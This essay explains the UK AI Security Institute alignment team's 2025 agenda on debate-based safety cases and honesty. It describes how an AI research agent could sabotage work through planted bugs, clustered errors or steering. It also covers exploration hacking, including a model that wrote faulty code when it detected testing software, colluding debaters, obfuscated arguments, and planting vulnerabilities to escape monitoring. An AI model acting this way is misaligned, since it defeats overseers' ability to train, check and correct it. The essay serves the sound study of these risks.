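# The UK AI Security Institute Alignment Team's research agenda of May 2025

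## What did the team propose, and why start with honesty?

In May 2025 the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published a plan for research on AI systems that might pursue seriously harmful actions outside human control. The team planned to sketch arguments that such a system is safe, identify the gaps in them, and pay specialists from other fields to fill those gaps. It chose to start with one property, honesty, and one training method, debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge.

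The UK government set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in February 2025. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that a state needs its own technical expertise to act responsibly on advanced AI. Much of the institute's work is testing other people's models. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

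Pfau (2025) introduced the alignment team as new in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk dated 23 April. Benjamin Hilton, Jacob Pfau, Marie Buhl and Geoffrey Irving signed the team's plan. Irving had worked on debate before joining. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* when all three were at OpenAI, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) developed its theory at Google DeepMind in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

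### The documents of May 2025

Readers easily confuse three texts from the same week. The institute-wide agenda, which covers topics from cyberattacks to emotional manipulation, came out on 6 May (techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025). On 7 May the team explained its own part in *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI alignment. The same four people, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), wrote the worked example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which they submitted on 6 May and revised on 8 May. *UK AISI Alignment Team* (Hilton, 2025) collects the post, a forum version of the paper and several follow-ups in one sequence.

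UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* covers the whole institute's work and devotes one section to alignment. The institute wrote that nobody has a reliable way to stop sufficiently capable AI systems from getting round safeguards, and that overseeing such systems will probably become unreliable too. It therefore asked whether developers can prevent systems from attempting harm in the first place. Its initial answer was to pursue honesty through a mix of mathematical guarantees and experiments. It aimed for an approach that would work for superintelligence as well as AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across most tasks), and expected to broaden the work beyond such guarantees as other promising approaches appeared.

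### Four terms

The team uses "alignment" to mean making an AI system reliably act as intended, so that it does not pursue seriously harmful actions of its own accord. AI researchers distinguish this from control, which is like locking the safe and installing a camera before leaving a house-sitter in charge. Alignment is like having good grounds to believe that the sitter would not steal. The institute works on both, and explained in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that it does not stop at control because human auditors can no longer keep up past some level of AI capability.

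A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* takes this definition from a British defence standard. For example, a landlord who wants to allow parties on a balcony might offer a load calculation, an inspection of the bolts and a limit of twenty guests. That argument would not show that the balcony is safe for forty. A safety case sketch makes the same argument but marks where evidence is missing, for example by noting that the bolts have not yet been inspected.

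Safety cases date from the British nuclear industry of 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026). These safety-assurance researchers think alignment researchers have borrowed the format badly. In aerospace, they point out, engineers make an engine safe to fly through decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step. AI safety cases tend to start at release, with the developer having found nothing wrong. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to the institute's earlier ones, because most of the debate sketch's argument rests on how developers train the system. But the sketch starts with a pre-trained model, so it leaves out many of the early design decisions that Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover.

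Scalable oversight is the search for ways to give AI systems accurate feedback on work that people cannot easily judge on their own. Similarly, a homeowner who cannot tell whether a rewiring job is sound can pay a second electrician to look for faults, then check the one socket that electrician complains about.

Debate turns that second opinion into a zero-sum training game. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of objection and reply until it reaches a point that a person can settle, rather than compare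 every possible destination. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Later experiments found an exception in obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

### Breaking the problem up

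The team planned to break down alignment proposals into safety case sketches that show where the gaps are, then work with alignment researchers and the wider research community to fill them. Debate was the first proposal the team broke down this way. Pfau expected that replacing debate with another oversight method would leave much the same subproblems.

This approach rests on an argument about coordination. A convincing case that a human-level system is aligned needs a theoretical reason why the training method works, data showing that the theory fits real models, and engineering that makes the method efficient enough to use. Each depends on the others, since even an elegant protocol is useless if nobody can implement it efficiently. Each researcher's most valuable work therefore depends on what everyone else is doing, which is hard to see from inside a single field. According to the UK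 AISI post, this leads researchers to favour problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on, and to neglect others that matter just as much. A map of the dependencies would let many people work in parallel. The team thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

The team's example was a problem it called "eliciting bad contexts", which is to find the inputs on which a model would behave badly when it has behaved well on everything so far. This gives interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, a goal far less ambitious than explaining a whole network. Oversight researchers can assume that someone else will solve the problem and continue their own work.

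Some problems are harder to break into parts. A commenter under the post, who did not expect debate to work but liked the subproblems, warned that some fuzzy notions grow when one tries to define them precisely. The commenter's example was "systematic human error", which, if modelled in enough detail, becomes as large as the alignment problem itself, too large to formalise first and apply afterwards. A reply from the team's side suggested a weaker assumption, that human judges are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions, and a protocol that reports uncertainty whenever errors of that size could change the answer. This narrows the problem, but the reply admitted that it still requires a big assumption about people.

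The team considered the work urgent because, according to the post's summary, "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI." This means that no method had been shown to be reliable, not that every method will fail. In its earlier account of safety cases, the institute had said that researchers disagreed widely about how likely severe risks are and whether particular safety methods work. Even someone who doubts that advanced systems will resist their safeguards could accept the summary's claim.

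### Why honesty

The team gave several reasons for starting with honesty, and they are not equally good.

One reason to start with honesty is that deception is a common route to harm. A system that hides safety-relevant information can defeat most other precautions, so the team thought honesty, at least in some domains, was probably necessary for superintelligent systems to be safe. This seems right, but the team claimed only that honesty addresses "a reasonable portion" of the risk. A powerful system could also do damage openly, or deceive people without making a false statement. Pfau described a model whose every answer is reasonable but which steers its users away from a line of research it could have told them about. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that debate might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading.

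People could also ask honest systems whether a proposed action might cause harm. Some later evidence supports a modest version of this. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training models to report their own rule-breaking and shortcuts. After its normal answer, the model writes a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. In a passage excerpted by Willison (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues' *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line, since a model that cheated keeps the reward for cheating and gets another for admitting it. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the training made GPT-5 much more likely to admit misbehaviour, but warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train the misbehaviour away. A confession covers only what a model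 has just done, however, and the team wanted forecasts about actions nobody has taken yet, which require a system to be well informed as well as honest.

The same gap affects the hope that honest systems could take over part of alignment research without sabotaging it. The team itself raised the objection that an AI researcher "could be honest but wrong". Honesty would prevent sabotage through false reports but not ordinary mistakes, so it may be necessary for trusting automated research but cannot be sufficient.

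The team's remaining reason for starting with honesty was tractability. They considered it relatively easy to define precisely, sometimes verifiable, and close to what several other research programmes were targeting. I would normally expect a reader to find this the weakest reason after looking at what the debate sketch measures.

 

In that sketch, honesty means outputting correct answers. Correctness is easy to define, but it is not what most people mean by honesty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something the system itself assesses to be false, and calls the concept "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. Later definitions also separate honesty from correctness. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) defines an honesty bug as a claim that conflicts with the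 model's own inner judgment at the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) ties honesty to how well justified a claim is, so a model can often be right and still be dishonest.

In two sets of benchmark results, a model's accuracy was not a reliable guide to its honesty. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% on accuracy and 69% on honesty, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94% on honesty with almost the same accuracy. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5 ranked first on factuality and last on honesty among the models tested on Dutch government tasks. The benchmarks define honesty differently, so their scores can't be compared with each other.

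The team knew it was using correctness as a stand-in for honesty, and listed a proper formalisation of honesty among its open problems. One advantage of the stand-in is that if a system reliably gives the correct answer to "could this action cause harm?", nobody needs to know what it believes or worry about honest mistakes. But correctness is a much harder target, because an honest system still fails whenever it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. The team hoped that a good definition of honesty would reduce what debate requires, including computing resources.

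### Guarantees that hold in the limit

The team's other distinctive choice was to seek asymptotic guarantees as evidence. The post defines an asymptotic guarantee as a proof that a process will meet some specification if it gets enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. In the institute-wide agenda's slightly different version, some claim about the system holds if a process such as training has converged. For debate, the theorem would be that both debaters are honest when neither can do better by changing strategy. Experiments would then have to show that training had reached that point.

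Pfau presented asymptotic guarantees as a middle ground between the usual practice of testing models on collections of questions and full formal verification. Nobody can write down all the relevant test cases in advance, and good behaviour in today's models may not carry over to more capable ones. Full formal verification would prove that a particular model obeys its specification on every possible input, for instance that it never writes code with a hidden back door. That would be the best evidence anyone could have, but the team thought it might be too hard to achieve. An asymptotic guarantee requires proving less, since the proof concerns the rules of the training game rather than the billions of numbers inside a finished network.

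It also guarantees less, because a theorem about the end point of training does not show how far from that point a real training run has stopped. A model might avoid certain strategies during training so that they never earn a reward, which the team calls exploration hacking. About a year earlier, the institute had listed asymptotic and formal proofs together as approaches that might not scale to the most advanced models. In May 2025 the team still described itself as far from a safety case of this kind.

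Even a successful guarantee would leave some errors. Results in learning theory typically guarantee a success rate of 1−ε, where ε is a small error rate, and treat the failures as random. A system that takes a million actions with an ε of 0.001 would fail about a thousand times. If sabotaging a project required ten particular actions to fail, and failures were random and independent, the chance of all ten failing would be 0.001¹⁰, or one in 10³⁰. But a system that could choose when to fail would need only ten of its thousand failures to sabotage the project, and its error rate would stay the same.

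Spot checks would not help much. An auditor who examined a thousand actions at random would expect to find about one failure in either case, and would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing at least one of the ten that mattered. So a bound on how often a system fails does not by itself limit how much harm it can do. Buhl and colleagues therefore assumed the worst about every remaining error and confined their sketch to settings where a few bad actions cannot cause unacceptable harm.

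## How would debate training show that an AI system is safe?

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, such as how a computer-using agent should cache its context, and the agent can use the datacentre in any way for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours. It then sends back something like a research paper, which replaces one or two weeks of human work. Afterwards, the developers reset the datacentre. A second copy of the system, which advises staff but cannot run code, would need its own similar safety case.

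Buhl and colleagues work through only one threat, that the agent sabotages research, for example by faking data or planting a bug in an experiment. They don't work through others, such as the agent hiding malware in its output or trying to escape. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed instances. Buhl and colleagues' sketch is meant for a more capable system, whose sabotage people might not be able to spot.

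A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause unacceptable harm.

### Has training reached an equilibrium?

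The theory about honesty applies only once neither debater could gain much from a different policy, meaning a different way of playing across all debates. If rewards level off and the answers look sensible, developers know that small changes to the policies no longer help, but a much better policy might still exist far from anything the debaters have tried.

Buhl and colleagues have little evidence that they haven't missed one. They need a proof that good strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power, and a reason to think ordinary training can find those strategies. To support the second point, they note that computers can quickly find equilibria in some simple games where one player commits first and every option fits in a table, but debate is more complex. They also suspect that exploration hacking is the main way training would reach the wrong equilibrium, but call this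 "mostly a hunch".

For example, a debater might know an argument that would expose its opponent's mistake but never use it. The judge could then never reward it, and the reward curve would flatten just as it would if the debater had no better argument.

Two debaters could collude by both holding back. Buhl (posting on the forum as Marie_DB) explained that a debater gives up reward when it keeps quiet about a flaw. Evidence that the debaters are not missing out on large rewards would therefore count against collusion, without anyone having to define scheming or work out the model's motives.

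To check whether a debater could have earned more reward, developers could freeze it and continue training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards do not fall much, it probably was not holding back. Developers could also estimate the minimum that further exploration should achieve by taking the best of many answers from a model they trust, or train a separate model to predict the gains from exploring more.

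Methods for eliciting bad contexts could also help. If a debater omits an argument in training but makes it when someone words the question differently, it could have made that argument in training. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a guarantee will require new ways of examining a model's internals.

Jang, Falck and colleagues showed in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that a model can resist training in this way, at least after researchers teach it how. They trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, to fail at certain tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the ability. One version was trained to choose wrong answers on a four-option biology test, and its accuracy rose from 25% to over 50%. Another always chose the shortest answer and did not improve, because its repeated attempts at a question all earned the same reward and the training method had no better attempt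 to reinforce.

A third version wrote faulty code only when its input included a line that loads the institute's testing software. It passed about 20% of test cases with that line and 65% without it. When the researchers trained this behavior strongly enough, reinforcement learning did not remove it.

These models were fairly easy to detect. A monitoring model could distinguish them from genuinely weak models by reading only their final outputs, and adding random noise to their weights partly restored the hidden skill. Training on examples of good work restored the skill within about 100 steps. This training would be harder to use on superhuman debaters, because developers might have no good answers to train them on.

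Jang and colleagues concluded that current frontier models have no natural tendency towards exploration hacking. Models rarely did it when a prompt told them only that they were in training. But when twelve models found information about their training in files, a judging model classed 18% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information and 23% when they contained the most. These rates seem too high to dismiss, although the models weren't actually being trained in this test and none of the experiments involved debate.

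A commenter on the safety case argued that solving exploration hacking completely would be almost as hard as solving alignment. Developers would need to make a model reveal anything it knows that they can check, including a password that trial and error would never find. The safety case sketch can tolerate some failures, so it doesn't require a complete solution, but it requires more than anyone can currently provide.

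### Does good play lead to true answers?

Researchers can check the system's answers against known ones for some mathematics, but debate is meant for questions whose answers people cannot check. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an ideal process they call M, which explores every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule at the end of every branch.

If a debate lasted ten turns with ten possible replies at each, M would need ten billion rulings to cover every branch. A single debate follows one branch and needs only one ruling. It can replace the full tree if the debaters are good enough to anticipate which branch will decide the question. Similarly, one game of Go between strong players gives evidence about which opening moves were best.

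The developer then has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true, even after slight changes. The first claim has to be proved mathematically, and the proof depends on prover-estimator debate, a new version of the game. No proof about the game can establish the second claim, because whether M's answers are true depends on whether explicit arguments lead to the truth and whether human judges are reliable.

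Research taste is difficult for debate because an experienced researcher may correctly sense that a project will fail without being able to explain why, and M cannot use a reason that nobody can put into words. This mostly limits which questions debate can answer. False answers that survive every challenge are more dangerous. For example, a debater might use "robust" in different senses in two branches, and judges who see only the ends of branches could accept both uses. Some older debate protocols catch this through cross-examination, but prover-estimator debate does not. The simulated judge could also misrepresent human judgement to help the debaters. Buhl and colleagues would test whether it is capable of such deception, but a sufficiently capable judge might fail that test.

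*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of the sketch's four authors, describes another problem. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, the paper notes, whereas judging whether an AI system is safe usually means combining many uncertain findings. Ten papers might each suggest that a model is not scheming, but all rely on the same mistaken theory of model behaviour. A judge could assess every paper correctly and still end up far too confident if nobody noticed that they shared this theory. So even a successful debate method might not be suited to judging whether an AI system is safe, which is one of the main questions alignment researchers want to answer.

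### Will the error rate stay low in use?

A system might change its behaviour after training because it faces new questions, or because it was only pretending to cooperate. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep training it while it works, so that it never reaches a point where it can safely stop pretending. Debaters would assess every action, for example by arguing over whether it is the right next step, and developers would update the system every k steps using the same rewards as before.

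As a further check, developers would train a version of the model to assess finished papers and accept one only if it passed n separate debates. Repeating the debate should catch a flaw that judges sometimes miss, but not one they always miss.

Online training can correct errors only after they happen, so the setting has to be low-stakes. Let ρ be the largest possible loss from one decision and k the number of decisions between updates. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at risk. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than ρk√T, up to a constant. Four times as many decisions would roughly double this limit, so the average loss per decision would shrink. But a remaining error rate of ε′ adds a term, ρε′T, which contributes the same amount per decision however many decisions there are.

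The evidence for this claim would mostly be about engineering, such as whether updates come often enough and reach every copy of the system. Developers would also have to decide what counts as one action, which is not obvious for an agent that works unsupervised for twelve hours. The greater danger is that the agent interferes with its own training inside the datacentre. Bowkis and colleagues still consider online learning a promising way to keep performance stable as conditions change. They worry more about how to judge the agent's work.

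### Are a few errors harmless?

Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case for every remaining error, so safety depends on whether the agent could take Z bad actions before the next reset, where Z is the number needed for successful sabotage.

They give no figures, but suppose for illustration that each task involves 200 actions, the error rate is 1%, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. The agent would make two errors per task on average. If errors were independent, it would make ten or more in about 4 of every 100,000 tasks.

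But an agent with the same error rate could make ten errors in every fifth task and none in the others, and so sabotage one task in five, 5,000 times as often. Errors might also cluster unintentionally. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems with the same weights and training data tend to make related mistakes, and that human reviewers also share biases.

The resets also matter because they are meant to keep errors from accumulating across tasks. In 100 isolated tasks with independent errors, the chance that at least one task reaches ten errors is about 0.4%. The agent would make about 200 errors in total, so if they accumulated, it would probably have the ten it needed after five or six tasks. This could happen if the agent interfered with the resets, or if separate copies arrived at the same plan without communicating. Online training could also make the agent more capable, so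 that it needed fewer than ten bad actions.

Buhl, writing as Marie_DB, agreed with a critic that this was the weakest part of the sketch. She thought it did not adequately address the possibility that the safeguards would not last, perhaps because the agent persuaded people to relax them.

An agent could sabotage research without making errors, by steering it through its choice of reasonable answers, as Pfau described. If developers asked which experiment to run next and there were eight equally good answers, the agent could always choose one that left a particular weakness unexamined, and its measured error rate could still be zero.

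The team's proposed remedy is "unexploitable search", which would make the agent choose randomly among similarly good answers. If one in eight of those answers served a hidden goal and the agent needed to give ten of them in a row, random selection would produce that sequence about once in a billion attempts.

To encourage this randomness, the team devised a game in which Bob secretly chooses a test for unwanted features, then Alice gives an answer. Bob wins if the test flags her answer and he can produce a similarly good one that it does not flag. Alice's best strategy is to vary her answers so that Bob cannot predict them.

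If computing power were unlimited and every bad answer had a harmless counterpart of similar quality, this would make at least half of Alice's answers harmless, which is still far from a safety guarantee. One critic preferred to penalise a model for departing from how a human would continue the work, but the team did not want to rely on a cheap supply of sufficiently capable people. UK AISI listed formally defining unexploitable search and testing it in practice as open problems.

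### What if one mistake is enough?

The argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can cause serious harm before retraining can help. With 200 actions and a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error is 87%. If a single error would cause a disaster, the error rate would have to fall to about one in five million to match the earlier risk of 4 in 100,000.

UK AISI's Alignment Project, a related research programme, gives the example of a model that plants a few vulnerabilities in a developer's most critical code and uses them to run without monitoring. AI companies may well want research agents to work on such code.

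Buhl and colleagues hope to extend their approach by having AI systems debate possible actions before the agent carries them out. Methods for finding bad contexts might also let developers train the agent on situations closer to those it will face in use. Buhl and colleagues are far from confident that either idea will work. For now, they see more promise in using early systems for alignment research under careful, low-stakes conditions.

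Even there, the authors do not think the argument is strong with current techniques. In the forum version, they added that they were not confident anyone could fix the gaps.

### Is a safety case the right format?

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases start too late and have too little risk analysis behind them. Safety engineers begin by listing hazards and estimating how likely and severe each one is. They remove or reduce what they can, then record who accepts the remaining risk. Without this process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used only to approve what the developer already planned to do.

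They also find AI researchers inconsistent about which harms matter. One framework counts only disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, although the same fault in a model could also cause smaller harms. They found that an earlier safety case on cyberattacks cited evidence for a claim without an argument for why the evidence supported it. They accept that the work has been valuable for thinking about deployment, but argue that the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to use them for AI if the methods behind that success do not carry over.

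Buhl and colleagues partly answer this criticism by basing their argument on the training method. The forum version says they learned this approach from other industries. They also plan for correction throughout the agent's use, and they leave enough gaps in the evidence that readers are unlikely to mistake the sketch for approval. But the complaint about hazards still holds. They name three threats but examine only one, leave experts to check whether the list is complete, and set no level of acceptable risk. That is reasonable for a research proposal, but a company deciding whether to use the agent would need much more.

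Bowkis and colleagues worry that if developers train research agents to win human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. A safety case based on that research could list hazards thoroughly and pass every review, but still be wrong.

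## Does debate make honesty the winning strategy?

The safety case depends on a proof that debaters who play well will give true answers. Theorists have proved this for debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, which gives a dishonest debater a way to win that the team has worked to block.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

The proof comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems take to solve. Suppose a judge can work only in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed in 2018 that two debaters with unlimited computing power, playing optimally, would let this judge decide any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes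 exponentially long.

One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A judge working alone would have to follow every line of play. With two perfect players, the judge can watch one game and see who wins.

According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, if the debaters can also cross-examine each other, the judge can decide any question in NEXP, which theorists believe is larger than the class the judge can decide without cross-examination. A yes answer to a NEXP question has a proof, but the proof can be exponentially long. A question of 100 characters might need a proof of 2¹⁰⁰ lines, which nobody could read. Under cross-examination, one debater can ask about any line of the other's proof, then ask again without letting the other see the rest of the debate. A debater who is making up the proof will eventually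 give inconsistent answers.

Both results assume that a debater can find any flaw in an opponent's argument, however well hidden.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

Beth Barnes tested debate without that assumption by running debates between people. Irving, who had hired her at OpenAI, described the experiments in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who had not seen the problem. When Barnes found a trick that let liars win, she changed the rules and ran more debates. This stopped several tricks, but there was one she could not find a way to stop.

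The liar would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake, and neither debater knew where it was. The honest debater could say that the argument seemed wrong, but the liar could reply that anyone who really knew of a flaw would point to it. The judge then had to weigh a plausible argument against a vague complaint.

A dishonest debater can also hide an error in a mathematical argument. A quick test will show that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but there is no known efficient way to find the two factors. A liar who insists that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but to show which one, the honest debater would have to factor the number.

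An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids this by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large piece of software, they would have to explain how every part works, although much of debate's appeal is that the judge only has to look at one part.

### A game about probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a game in which the honest player doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks her answer into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, says how likely each one is, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. The main theorem in the first preprint contained an error, which the authors corrected in a July 2026 revision. The game works like this:

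1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A program makes a random draw at Bob's odds, and Alice earns a small reward if the result matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then offers q subclaims that would settle the question.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, taking into account how the earlier ones came out. The program draws true or false for each at those odds, then works out whether the main claim follows.
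4. If Alice said "too low", she receives the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the opposite amount. Bob loses whatever she gains.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the players repeat the process on it for higher stakes.
6. After d rounds, a human judges the last small claim, and the players settle up against that verdict.

For example, Bob might say a claim is 20% likely, then assign its parts probabilities that together imply 70%. If Alice had said "too low", she would gain half a point on average, before adjusting for that round's stakes.

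Bob can beat a lying Alice without knowing the true answers, as long as he has probabilities that she can't tell apart from them. In the proof, he starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If some simple test built from Alice's own moves can distinguish his probabilities from the true answers, he adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains, so Alice can't reliably predict which way he is wrong.

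An honest Alice also needs stability, which limits how much small errors can add up. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by at most δ changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρδ. If Bob misjudges the main claim and wants his later answers to look consistent, he must misjudge at least one subclaim by at least 1/ρ of the original error. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so he gains nothing by hiding the error, and Alice can trace it through the subclaims to the human judge.

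Under these rules, an Alice who always answers correctly earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If she answers only some fraction of questions correctly, Bob can limit her average reward to that fraction of 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small allowance, η. With ρ = 2 and three rounds, an Alice who is always right earns 0.0625, while one who is right 80% of the time earns about 0.05. Developers could therefore use her average reward to check whether training had worked.

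The main result concerns an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob finds his best response. Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim on all but a fraction ε of questions, and her arguments are stable on all but a fraction ε of them. The revised proof shows that she answers less than a fraction 5ε of questions wrongly. If ε is 1%, that is fewer than one in twenty. This is an average over questions, so the judge could still reward the wrong player in a particular debate.

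Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computing needs as comparable to Alice's, but their proof allows him far more. Their limit on the size of his strategy grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and each step may consult Alice. To get the 5ε result in the example above, η has to be about 0.0006, so the 1/η² factor alone is about 2.6 million. A trained network might need much less. But the proof's method for constructing Bob can't be run in practice, because it uses the true answers at every step. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

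### One false claim in a hundred

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. One is false, but neither player knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to choose one subclaim to challenge, so he would find the flaw one time in 100.

In the new game, he can give each subclaim a probability of 0.99. If Alice picks one and says that 0.99 is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing.

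Bob's probabilities give the whole argument no chance of being right, even though each of the 100 subclaims has a 99% chance overall, because he knows that exactly one is false. The rules let him use this knowledge, since he gives each probability after seeing how the earlier subclaims came out. He gives the first subclaim 99/100. If it comes out true, he gives the second 98/99, and so on until the last, which gets zero if all the others were true. Once one comes out false, he gives the rest a probability of 1. The whole argument would have a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, if the subclaims were independent.

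If Bob treated the subclaims as independent, he would contradict himself by giving the conclusion a probability of zero in one round and 37% in the next, and Alice could gain the difference.

But suppose all 100 subclaims are true and Alice knows it. A dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities and make her correct argument look certain to fail. An error of 0.01 on each subclaim would change the conclusion's probability from 1 to 0, so ρ has to be at least 100. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, which is 100 for one round and no better than checking a subclaim at random.

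Bob would also need an absurd amount of computation, since 2^(3q) is about 10⁹⁰ when q is 100. Alice could reduce this by splitting the argument in half, then splitting each half again, until she reached single subclaims. Each step would have a ρ of only 2, but over seven steps that would multiply to 2⁷, or 128, so the original problem would remain.

An argument based on many separate findings can do much better. Suppose the conclusion holds if at least 50 of 100 findings are true. If all 100 are true and Bob lowers each probability by 0.01, he implies that one finding is false on average. The conclusion fails only when at least 51 are false, which has a probability of at most 1/51. In this case ρ is just under 2.

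The stability requirement therefore limits which true arguments can win, but Alice still can't gain by lying with an unstable argument. For questions without stable arguments, debate would be safe but not very useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, which often depend on every step being right, and use the probability game for messier evidence.

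They also show how to make an unstable argument stable by taking a vote across many independent pieces of evidence for each claim. But nothing in the game checks whether the evidence is independent. If it isn't, the vote could make a false conclusion look well supported, so independence becomes a safety requirement. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten alignment papers share one mistaken theory, so they would not meet this requirement.

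Irving has pointed out another reason to require that Alice can answer her own subclaims. Without this rule, someone could rewrite almost any problem algebraically so that it formally had plenty of independent evidence. This would satisfy the stability condition, but the debaters couldn't use the evidence.

Most real arguments also have at least one fragile step. For instance, a debater might restate the question before offering evidence, and a mistake in the restatement would ruin everything that followed. UK AISI suspects that accidental mistakes at such points do less harm than deliberate ones, so a protocol that only had to prevent deliberate mistakes might need less stability. Formalising that intuition is one of the team's open problems.

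### What if the judges are wrong?

The theorem assumes that human judgement is correct, but people may be wrong about a whole topic, or a debater may find a way to manipulate them. To address this, the team proposes a protocol that reports uncertainty whenever a small, unknown fraction of wrong judgements could reverse the answer.

Suppose an answer depends on a majority of 1,000 human judgements, and up to 1% may be wrong. Ten errors could reduce a result of 600 to 400 only to 590 to 410, but they could reverse a result of 505 to 495. If all 1,000 judgements had to be right, a single error could change the answer, and the protocol would always be uncertain. So the arguments that still work when judges make errors look much like the stable ones.

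A low error rate among judges may not help if a debater can choose the questions. A debater who knew that judges misunderstood one topic could direct every debate towards it. Even if that topic covered only 1% of possible questions, it could make up most of the questions judges saw. The team therefore wants Bob to be able to block requests for human judgement that exploit a bias. In their July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still hoped that future protocols would add protection against systematic human error.

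### What have experiments shown?

Irving said in the 2026 interview that current models can debate for only a couple of turns before their accuracy declines. People can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. He expects superintelligent systems to manage long debates too, so researchers may learn little from experiments on today's models about the arguments that worry him most. He told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem," referring to obfuscated arguments.

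That is a striking statement from a co-author of prover-estimator debate a year after the paper came out, but it is consistent with the mathematics. The game stops a dishonest debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, but it does not guarantee that an honest debater with a fragile argument can win.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. According to the safety case sketch, three studies from 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped judges reach correct answers when the debaters had information the judges lacked. Two studies from 2022 and one from 2024 did not find the same benefit when this gap was smaller or absent. The second group of studies seems closer to the problem debate is meant to solve, because a superhuman system's advantage over its judge would often be better reasoning rather than extra information.

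None of this rules out obfuscated arguments in AI debates. Irving thought the experiments that followed Barnes's were too small or too weak in other ways to detect such arguments, and wanted datasets designed to elicit them.

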